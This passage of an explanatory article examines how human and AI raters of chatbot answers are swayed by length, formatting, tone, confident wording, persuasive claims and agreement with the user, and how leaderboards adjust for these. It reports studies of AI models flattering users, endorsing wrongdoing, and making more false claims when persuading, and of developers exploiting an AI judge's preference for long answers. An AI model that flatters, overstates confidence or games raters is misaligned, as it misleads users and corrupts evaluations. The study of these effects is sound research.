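The crowd raters didn't improve even when they rated accuracy alone, scoring short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. GPT-4 had sometimes identified an error and preferred the answer anyway, so asking it about accuracy separately could make its ratings reflect those errors. Most crowd raters had probably missed the errors, and a separate accuracy rating doesn't show them which claims are false.

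A 2023 model wrote these answers after being asked to make mistakes. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot than the Floga error.

### What people expect from a model

A rater can also start forming an impression of a model before it has written anything. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, asked 162 people to work with one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first saw a landing page that gave a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of the participants, a stronger model from the same family for another third, and a weaker one from that family for the rest.

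Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Before starting, people who had read the overselling page rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the underselling page. The gap narrowed after they used the models but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually had, and the description had no clear effect on it.

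The researchers also looked at what predicted changes in each person's opinion of the model, measuring separately how useful and easy to use it seemed and how intelligent it seemed. The quality of a person's work had coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 for these two measures, where 0 means no relationship, and neither was clearly different from zero. Whether the model had met expectations had coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50, and growth in people's confidence in doing the tasks with it had coefficients of 0.47 and 0.36.

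The study found no relationship with performance, but its noisy scores could have hidden a modest one. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with human scores. Human raters agreed with each other no better. The scores were still good enough to detect that stronger models produced better work. Unsurprisingly, people who said a model had exceeded their expectations thought more highly of it afterwards. Because the tasks were creative, the study is better evidence about perceived quality than about factual correctness.

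Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards partly measures how well companies manage expectations. Their experiment doesn't test this for blind votes, because participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using. Arena's raters see two unnamed answers and no sales pitch. A general belief that AI has become very good should affect both answers in a pair about equally. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Arena's raters became harder to please while their comparisons stayed steady.

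The researchers recommend hiding model names, but note that this works only if people can't recognise a model from its writing. Their results apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and to ratings inside a chatbot's own app, where the name is on the screen. The reasoning and creativity scores on the landing pages came from Arena's leaderboards, so a high preference score may lead people to rate a model more generously when they use it later.

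Universities have had a similar problem with student ratings of teaching. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported that professional audiences gave good ratings to "Dr. Fox", an actor whose lively lecture had deliberately meaningless content. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) repeated the study with the original video and found that students enjoyed the lecture but didn't think they had learned from it. *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (Marsh and Ware, 1981) reanalysed two experiments that came after the original study. When students had a reason to learn, the lecturer's delivery affected their ratings of enthusiasm, and the content affected their ratings of knowledge. Without that reason, delivery mattered more than content for every kind of rating. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*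 (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) combined 97 studies that compared classes taking the same course with different teachers. Ratings had a correlation of 0.23 with learning, compared with 0.43 in an influential 1981 analysis. The correlation fell to 0.12 after a correction for the inflated results of small studies, and the corrected figure was about zero among studies that took students' earlier ability into account.

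### Where raters do well

People are good at noticing failures they can see just by reading an answer. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters almost always preferred an answer to the right question over an answer to a different one, and they largely agreed about which answers were refusals. Votes are therefore a good way to identify a model that often ignores the question or refuses to help, a problem that was more common in 2023 than it is now.

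Raters also do better when they can see the evidence. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to identify claims that the post didn't support. Invented facts were among the features people consistently disliked most, along with excessive brevity and material that strayed from the main point. Raters could find an invented fact by rereading the post. But the analysis is only correlational, and summaries with invented facts may have had other faults.

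Raters may not check an answer against its source even when they have it. In the follow-up by Hosking and colleagues, which included summaries of news articles, crowdworkers found that 5.0% of ordinary answers misrepresented information in the request, while the researchers found 15.2%. Raters had everything they needed on the screen, but they still had to compare the two texts line by line.

Expertise makes some checks almost effortless. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous dose at once, while another rater would have to look it up and might not think to do so. But that expertise doesn't help with a question about tax law, and even in their own field, experts need time to check a claim they don't recognise.

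On Arena, raters write the questions themselves, and people often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer. Some ask questions they can already answer, such as the 205 prompts about the number of r's in "strawberry". Those raters can easily tell which model is right, but their votes are weak evidence of which model to trust on questions they can't answer.

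## Length, formatting and tone, and how they are adjusted for

Raters who don't check an answer's claims can still see how long it is, how it is laid out and how friendly it sounds. These surface features can change while the claims stay the same, and they are strongly related to votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which people compare two answers during an ordinary chat. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

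Several leaderboards now adjust their scores for such differences. The calculation is simple, but it makes a score a better measure of correctness only if raters preferred the longer answers for reasons other than correctness.

### Style control

In August 2024 the researchers behind Arena wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. They suspected style. The method they published in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* is called style control, and it adds surface features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

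P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Z·γ)

As before, β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Z is a list of differences between the two answers, and γ is a list of weights, one for each difference. Z·γ means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. The first version had four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. (The last three are elements of Markdown, the simple markup that chat sites turn into formatted text.)

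For each feature, the difference starts as a proportion:

(A − B) / (A + B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the proportion is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the difference only in the second. LMSYS then rescales the proportions so that one unit equals one standard deviation, which makes the weights for different features comparable.

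A computer estimates the strengths and the weights together from the same votes. It can separate them because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from vote to vote. Suppose model X beats model Y 56% of the time when X's answer is one standard deviation longer, 50% when the answers are equally long, and 44% when X's is one standard deviation shorter. The best-fitting strengths are then equal, and length accounts for all the variation in X's win rate. If X usually writes more, it will rank above Y on the ordinary leaderboard and tie with Y on the adjusted one.

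LMSYS reported these weights:

| Features in the calculation | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes length and all three kinds of formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's answer has a σ(0.249) = 56% chance of winning. This is an advantage of 0.249 × 173.7, or about 43 points on the Elo scale. Increasing all three kinds of formatting by one standard deviation each adds only 0.074, or about 13 points.

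Formatting looks more important when length is left out of the calculation. The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. When two features usually occur together, the weight on each depends heavily on whether the other is included.

### What it did to the rankings

The models in the 2024 data are long out of date, but their movements show how the adjustment works. These are ranks on the overall leaderboard:

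| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. On prompts that Arena classed as hard, Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. GPT-4o-mini, whose high rank had prompted the question, and Grok-2-mini both dropped below most of the leading models.

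Length has by far the largest weight, but adjusting for formatting alone moved Opus further than adjusting for length alone. A model's score changes by the weight multiplied by how unusual the model's style is, so a small weight can still matter for a model with very unusual formatting. Opus probably used much less Markdown than other models.

A change in rank can also make a small change in score look large. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, because Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate with confidence. Where scores are this close, a model that loses a few dozen points can fall ten places.

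### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena still uses style control. The leaderboard history it released in April 2026 has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web development, images and video.

Style control seems to be the default for ordinary chat, since Arena treated search as an exception. In August 2025 it switched the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied how style affects votes there, because the effects differed from those in ordinary chat. Arena's 2026 corrections for left-hand answers and for models from the same maker use the same technique as style control, adding a regression term for each bias.

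The features that the current default adjusts for are less clear. Arena released votes in July 2025 with token and Markdown counts for use in style control, so style control still covered length and formatting then. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives formatting, length and tone as examples of presentation that can win votes for wrong answers, but does not list what the adjustment includes.

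Arena has published newer weights since August 2024. It included them when it extended the method to tone in 2025, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* plots them over time and describes them as fairly stable. Researchers can estimate their own weights from the 140,000 conversations in that release, using the ranking code that LMArena made public as *Arena-Rank* in December 2025.

### Emoji and emotion

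In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, after noticing that new models had become more emotionally expressive. It counted the emoji and used an AI model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to read each conversation and sort the chatbot's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. Arena instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was happy or sad.

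Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena left out the formatting features.

A 64% win rate is equivalent to a lead of 100 rating points, but tone may not account for all of it. The win rate isn't adjusted for which models wrote the cheerful answers. If the best models of early 2025 were also the most cheerful, some of those wins came from their other strengths.

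Raters also sometimes favor harsh answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voting for the chatbot that goes along with it. In those conversations the harsh tone is part of what the user asked for, so it is hardly a surface feature. The same tone would be a fault in an answer about tax returns, but a single weight for "very negative" averages over both cases.

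### Asking about equal length

AI judges also favor longer answers. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers originally did not adjust for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once developers started competing on the test, it became clear that they could exploit the judge's preference much further than people's.

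Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. They fitted a formula with three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + length + instruction)

The model term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. The length term is a weight multiplied by the difference in length between their responses, compressed so that the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the first. The instruction term allows for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. After all three terms are fitted, the length term is set to zero and the win rate is recalculated.

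To test the adjustment, they told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when it was concise to 64.3% when it was detailed. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, and several open models with long answers fell eight places.

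The adjustment also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models compared, this improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). It also doesn't show that the adjusted scores are closer to correctness, because Arena had no style control at the time and its ranking still reflected voters' preferences about length. The agreement probably improved because GPT-4 Turbo's ratings favored long answers even more than people's did, and the adjustment removed the excess. Dubois and colleagues called Arena a "silver standard" and noted that its users may focus on surface features instead of factual accuracy.

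### Why the longer answer won

LMSYS treats length as a confounder, something that affects both a supposed cause and its outcome. Hot weather, for example, increases both ice cream sales and drownings, so a study of whether ice cream causes drownings should adjust for the weather. Dubois and colleagues instead call length an "undesirable mediator". A mediator is a step between cause and outcome, as when rain causes accidents by making roads slippery. Mediator is the better word for comparing models, because the choice of model affects the length of the answer and not the other way round.

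Adjusting for a confounder usually improves an estimate, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. For example, rain causes accidents largely by making roads slippery, so it will look nearly harmless if a researcher adjusts for slipperiness. That estimate is useful for studying whether rain causes accidents in some other way, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to drive.

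Length can lead to a vote in at least three ways:

- It can be a distraction. A model pads its answer by restating the question and summarizing itself at the end, and raters take the bulk for thoroughness.
- It can carry content. Someone asks why a car won't start. One model gives two likely causes, while the other gives five, with a way to test for each. The second answer is longer because it has more in it.
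- It can be a by-product of careful reasoning. On a question about loan payments, one model works through the calculation and gets the right total more often. Raters vote for the right total and would have been just as happy without the working.

Suppose that in each case model Y's answers are one standard deviation longer than model X's, Y wins 56% of votes, and length closely tracks whatever raters are responding to. The regression then gives length a weight of about 0.249 every time. The table shows Y's lead in points and the lead it should have if the aim is to rank models by substance. The last row is a different invented case, in which Y's answers are no longer than X's but sound more confident, and confidence adds 0.4 to the sum inside σ.

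| Why Y wins | Lead before adjustment | Lead after adjustment | Lead it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| More useful content | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Careful reasoning | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Confident tone, same length | 69 | 69 | 0 |

Style control gives the right result when extra length is padding. When the length comes from useful content and careful reasoning, style control removes too much of Y's credit for being better. Y would lose all of that credit if length tracked content and reasoning exactly, but in practice the correlation is loose, so Y would lose only some of it.

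The first three rows have the same votes and lengths, so they look identical in the data. To tell them apart, researchers need answers that have been checked for correctness, or answers edited so that only the length differs.

In the last row, the adjustment does too little. Both answers have the same length and formatting, so every number in Z is zero, and Y keeps a lead that comes entirely from its tone. The leaderboard's "style control" adjusts only for the parts of style it measures, though readers may assume from the name that style no longer matters.

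Adjusting for measured features can increase the influence of an unmeasured one. Suppose Y sounds confident partly because it leaves out caveats, which makes its answers half a standard deviation shorter than X's. If raters reward length for its own sake, the shorter answers lower Y's score by about 22 points, so its lead before adjustment is 48 points instead of 69. Style control then adds those points back and restores the 69-point lead, which makes the adjusted score a worse measure of correctness than the original.

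Dubois and colleagues showed that adjusting for length can remove too much. They cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriate for a model that mostly writes fragments, but the length-adjusted win rate was 25.9%. Because the bad answers were all short, the regression attributed their losses to length, and setting the length term to zero discounted those losses. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the length weight small, which lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

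Submitting fragments to a leaderboard would have to be deliberate, but milder versions of the same problem are probably common. Refusals are usually short, and people dislike them, so some of the weight on length may reflect that dislike. An answer that a model breaks off halfway is also short, and its incompleteness should count against it.

Adjusting for loading time may also penalize models for useful reasoning. Scale AI makes this adjustment, along with those for length and formatting, because its users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to appear. It suspects that they associated the wait with deeper thought, but adds that some factor it didn't measure could be responsible. "Thinking" models are slower because they reason at length before they reply. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh. That drop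 was fair if users were only impressed by the wait, but not if the extra reasoning had improved the answers. Thinking models did beat their ordinary counterparts on harder prompts, but most of Scale AI's prompts were not hard, and the extra reasoning made little difference on those.

The case for adjusting is stronger when a difference in style clearly has nothing to do with the answer. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, and Scale AI showed users this text unchanged beside neatly formatted answers from other models. Adjusting for Markdown raised o3 from ninth to fifth. The formatting depended partly on how Scale AI had connected to the model, so it was poor evidence of o3's knowledge.

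LMSYS listed most of these limits when it introduced style control. It called its analysis "still observational", meaning that it had measured the style of existing answers rather than assigning styles at random. As an example of what could go wrong, it noted that setting out reasoning step by step (chain of thought) can make an answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomized trials. In 2025, Arena repeated the warning for tone, since cheerful answers might also be better.

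By July 2026 Arena was arguing that there is nothing wrong with rewarding style, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. The danger, in its view, is that readers miss errors in an attractive answer. It considered style only an indirect sign of that problem, so it added the ranking with automated fact-checks.

Style control is still useful for checking how much a ranking depends on presentation, though it doesn't show which model was right more often. ChatGPT-4o-latest came first in 2024 with and without it, so its lead didn't depend on long answers full of bullet points, but Grok-2-mini's sixth place did.

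### Charts, tables and running time

Chat answers are mostly text, so length and Markdown cover much of how they look. AI agents now produce whole reports with charts and tables, where presentation is harder to separate from content. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a data analysis site where users upload their own data and ask a question. Two unnamed AI models each spend about 12 minutes analysing the data and write a report, typically 13 pages long, and the user picks the better one.

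In four months the site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. The researchers measured nine features of each analysis and, like Arena, added them to a Bradley–Terry regression. They ran it once for each feature, adjusting only for which models were competing, and once with all nine features together. The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.68 means one standard deviation more of a feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.68, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 63%.

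| Feature | How often the report with more of it won | Odds ratio, adjusting for model | Odds ratio, adjusting for model and the other eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69% | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| Figures | 57% | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Tables | 69% | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| Words | 68% | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| Pages | 50% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The longer report won 68% of the time, but much of that advantage arises because the models that write more also tend to win more, and the rest disappears after adjusting for figures, tables and running time. The last two odds ratios in the table are below 1, but both have wide margins of error (0.52 to 1.26 for words), so extra words could moderately reduce a report's chance of winning, slightly increase it, or have no effect. Long reports tend to have more of the other features too, and 2,000 votes are not enough to separate their effects completely.

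These results count against the idea that raters simply reward bulk, and they don't show that charts distracted raters. A chart in a data analysis can show the main result, and a longer run may include more checks. Among the users who gave a reason for their vote, 61% said the winner was more complete, 48% said it was more accurate and 32% said it had better charts. One user, voting on an analysis of house prices, cited regression diagnostics and five-fold cross-validation, two standard ways of testing whether a statistical model can be trusted. That user was rewarding substance, even though an analysis with such tests usually takes longer and contains more tables.

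The finding on running time is also incomplete, because the votes compare only finished reports and so leave out most signs of impatience. When users gave up on one analysis after the other had finished, they did so within ten minutes four times out of five.

Sun and colleagues then had three AI judges vote on 500 of the same pairs. Each judge agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures in 70% of cases, compared with an average of 57% for the judges, and the report with more pages in 69% of cases, compared with 58%. The judges tended to prefer analyses that had used more tools and produced more files, and their explanations put more emphasis on validation and on whether the statistics supported the conclusions. The judges' rankings of the 12 models only loosely matched the human ranking, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.64.

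The 500 pairs may not be typical of the site. Across all the votes, the report with more pages won 50% of the time and the one with more figures won 57%, well below the rates for human votes in the sample. A random sample of comparable pairs would not differ this much by chance. The gap between people and judges might therefore be smaller, or at least different, on the full set.

In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while the human users chose it 41% of the time. In one of these disagreements, about survival times, the user preferred the report with stronger charts. All three judges preferred the other. Two of them explained that it correctly handled people whose outcomes were still unknown when the study ended, and that it didn't treat the lack of a significant difference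 as proof that two groups were the same.

The persuasion confound would produce this pattern, but 37 pairs is a very small sample. The human figure comes from 15 choices, and its margin of error runs from about 25% to 56%, so it is compatible with users choosing at random between the two qualities. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct before they voted, so their votes could be expected to mostly match their own opinions. They may well have been right about the survival analysis. Without a verified label for each report, the comparison shows that people and AI judges disagree about how much charts should count, but not how often the people's choice was wrong.

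## Confident wording, persuasive argument and agreement with the rater

Adjusting for length and Markdown doesn't remove differences in how sure answers sound, how well they argue and how far they agree with the person who asked. Each of these can win votes for a wrong answer. They tend to occur together, since a chatbot that tells users they are right usually says so firmly and gives reasons. Several researchers have therefore tried to vary one at a time.

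### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested confidence in their follow-up experiment. They gave five language models hidden instructions that changed the tone of their answers. Under one instruction, the model had to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. Under another, it had to sound authoritative and persuasive. A third required simple words, as if talking to a child, and a fourth required long words and technical terms. Including answers in the models' normal style, the experiment produced 1,500 texts.

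Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the texts for quality, marked errors in them, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

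| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowd | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd marked the most factual errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, but the researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. If the researchers' rates hold for the whole set, the crowd caught at most 9% of the factual errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

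The crowd also missed repetition in assertive answers, a fault they could have found without looking anything up. They marked 1.2% of these answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For answers in the normal style, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. A confident tone may therefore make people read less critically in general, as well as making particular claims more believable. Complex wording had less effect on how raters judged the facts. The crowd found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

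The researchers' own figures are rough because they split 300 examples among five styles, about 60 each. The rates for cautious and assertive answers therefore come from roughly 6 and 14 factual errors. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be. The researchers also weren't independent judges, and the models date from 2023.

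Quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of causation is unclear, since raters may like assertive answers or may perceive good answers as assertive. Raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, so an answer that convinced them because it was good would have scored as assertive.

The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose which answers got them. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than normal ones for quality, and cautious answers scored lowest. But pretending not to know the topic can make an answer worse as well as less confident. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin, which gave raters good reason to mark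 the answer down.

### Longer explanations and stated doubt

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question, an AI model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They changed only the explanation and kept the answer the same. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the researchers chose them so that the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

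With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the exam answers were right and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured the second problem with AUC, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. People scored about 0.59 with each of the three models, while the models' own confidence, calculated from their internal probabilities, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the reader.

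In another experiment, 179 people saw explanations that opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The rest of the explanation was long, short or omitted. For one of the models, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones had 34. The researchers used every combination of confidence and length about equally often for each question, so neither depended on whether the answer was right.

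People believed an answer more when it was worded confidently and when its explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure".

Few of these people knew the subjects well. In the exam experiments, they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

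The study measured trust in single answers, not votes between two, but it still gives a reason to expect longer answers to win votes even when the extra length is not padding. An explanation can be relevant to the question and seem to support the answer without helping the reader tell whether it is true.

### Arguments that change opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI model. Most of the models had instructions to persuade the person to take one side of the issue. The researchers measured the persuasive effect by comparison with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707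 issues, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The models used one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the values a person already holds, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the person's own views. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

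The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to grade each one for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy was often lower where the models were more persuasive. GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the newer version was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

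The researchers also looked at 500 conversations from the combinations of model, strategy and training that they predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate across all conversations. That is roughly six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one overall. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 5 to 16.

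The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make information up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

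### From opinions to ratings

A vote on Arena differs from these conversations in several ways. Nobody has told the models to persuade the rater, who also has a second answer to compare. Many of the questions have a correct answer, which most political issues don't. And changing someone's opinion doesn't always earn their approval, since a person can accept an argument and still dislike how a chatbot made it.

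A single answer probably also persuades less than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than the messages those models wrote, which implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points. That is still a large effect for 200 words, and what most raters see is closer to a single message than to a conversation.

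People respond to the number of relevant-looking facts without knowing how many are true, and this effect is the most likely to carry over to raters. Someone given 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation has about 25 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply. Raters have the same difficulty checking a detailed answer. If each claim makes an answer seem slightly better informed, and nobody notices the false ones, a model can gain votes by adding claims even as its accuracy falls.

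No one in these experiments chose between two answers, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by adding true and false claims to an answer and seeing whether raters reward both equally.

### Agreement with the user

A chatbot can also please people by taking their side. Researchers call this sycophancy when the chatbot tells users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. The early evidence that votes reward it comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the training data that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. They then predicted the votes with a formula like the two-term model of a vote, but with 23 terms:

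P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of the votes set aside for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

The features with the largest effects each raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, other things being equal, so no single feature decided the votes. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though it wasn't always first. Truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, also helped an answer win.

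This analysis doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. If a user correctly says that whales are mammals, a good answer will agree, and it deserves to win. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with that distinction. The study used an AI grader to label the claims users made and to score how strongly each answer agreed with them, from firm challenge to explicit approval. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

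They applied it to votes from Arena, to Anthropic's data and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| What the user claimed | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
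| A valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| A contested moral or personal claim | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| An invalid moral or personal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Overall, users only weakly prefer answers that agree with them. In about half of the Arena comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the one that agreed more won 59% of the time. The results for valid factual claims suggest that some of this advantage is deserved.

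The exception is Arena's result for invalid moral and personal claims, such as a user's insistence that reading his partner's messages was justified. A good answer should push back on these claims, but raters favored the more agreeable answer by a wide margin (23.4%). The preference on Arena was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3%) than when they were low (7.8%). The 23.4% may come from a small sample, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. It also depends on the grader's opinion of which moral claims were invalid.

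The differences between datasets matter as much as the averages. Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment's raters took part in a study of people's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently in these roles, in which case their preference for agreement would partly result from how a site collects its votes. The datasets also contain different questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the role.

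### A randomized test of taking the user's side

All of these votes are observational, so an answer that agrees with the rater may also be better or worse in other ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran experiments that randomized whether a person received agreement.

The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask others to judge them. In 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also approved of 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a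 document.

The experiments involved 2,405 people. About two-thirds of them imagined being the author of one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. In every experiment, people rated the agreeing replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They also said they were more likely to come back to the chatbot for similar questions after an agreeing reply.

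Chatbots that agreed with people about a quarrel made them more certain that they had been right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those whose chatbot had taken their side apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose chatbot had disagreed. Many participants described the agreeing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a rater can reward flattery while believing that the answer was impartial.

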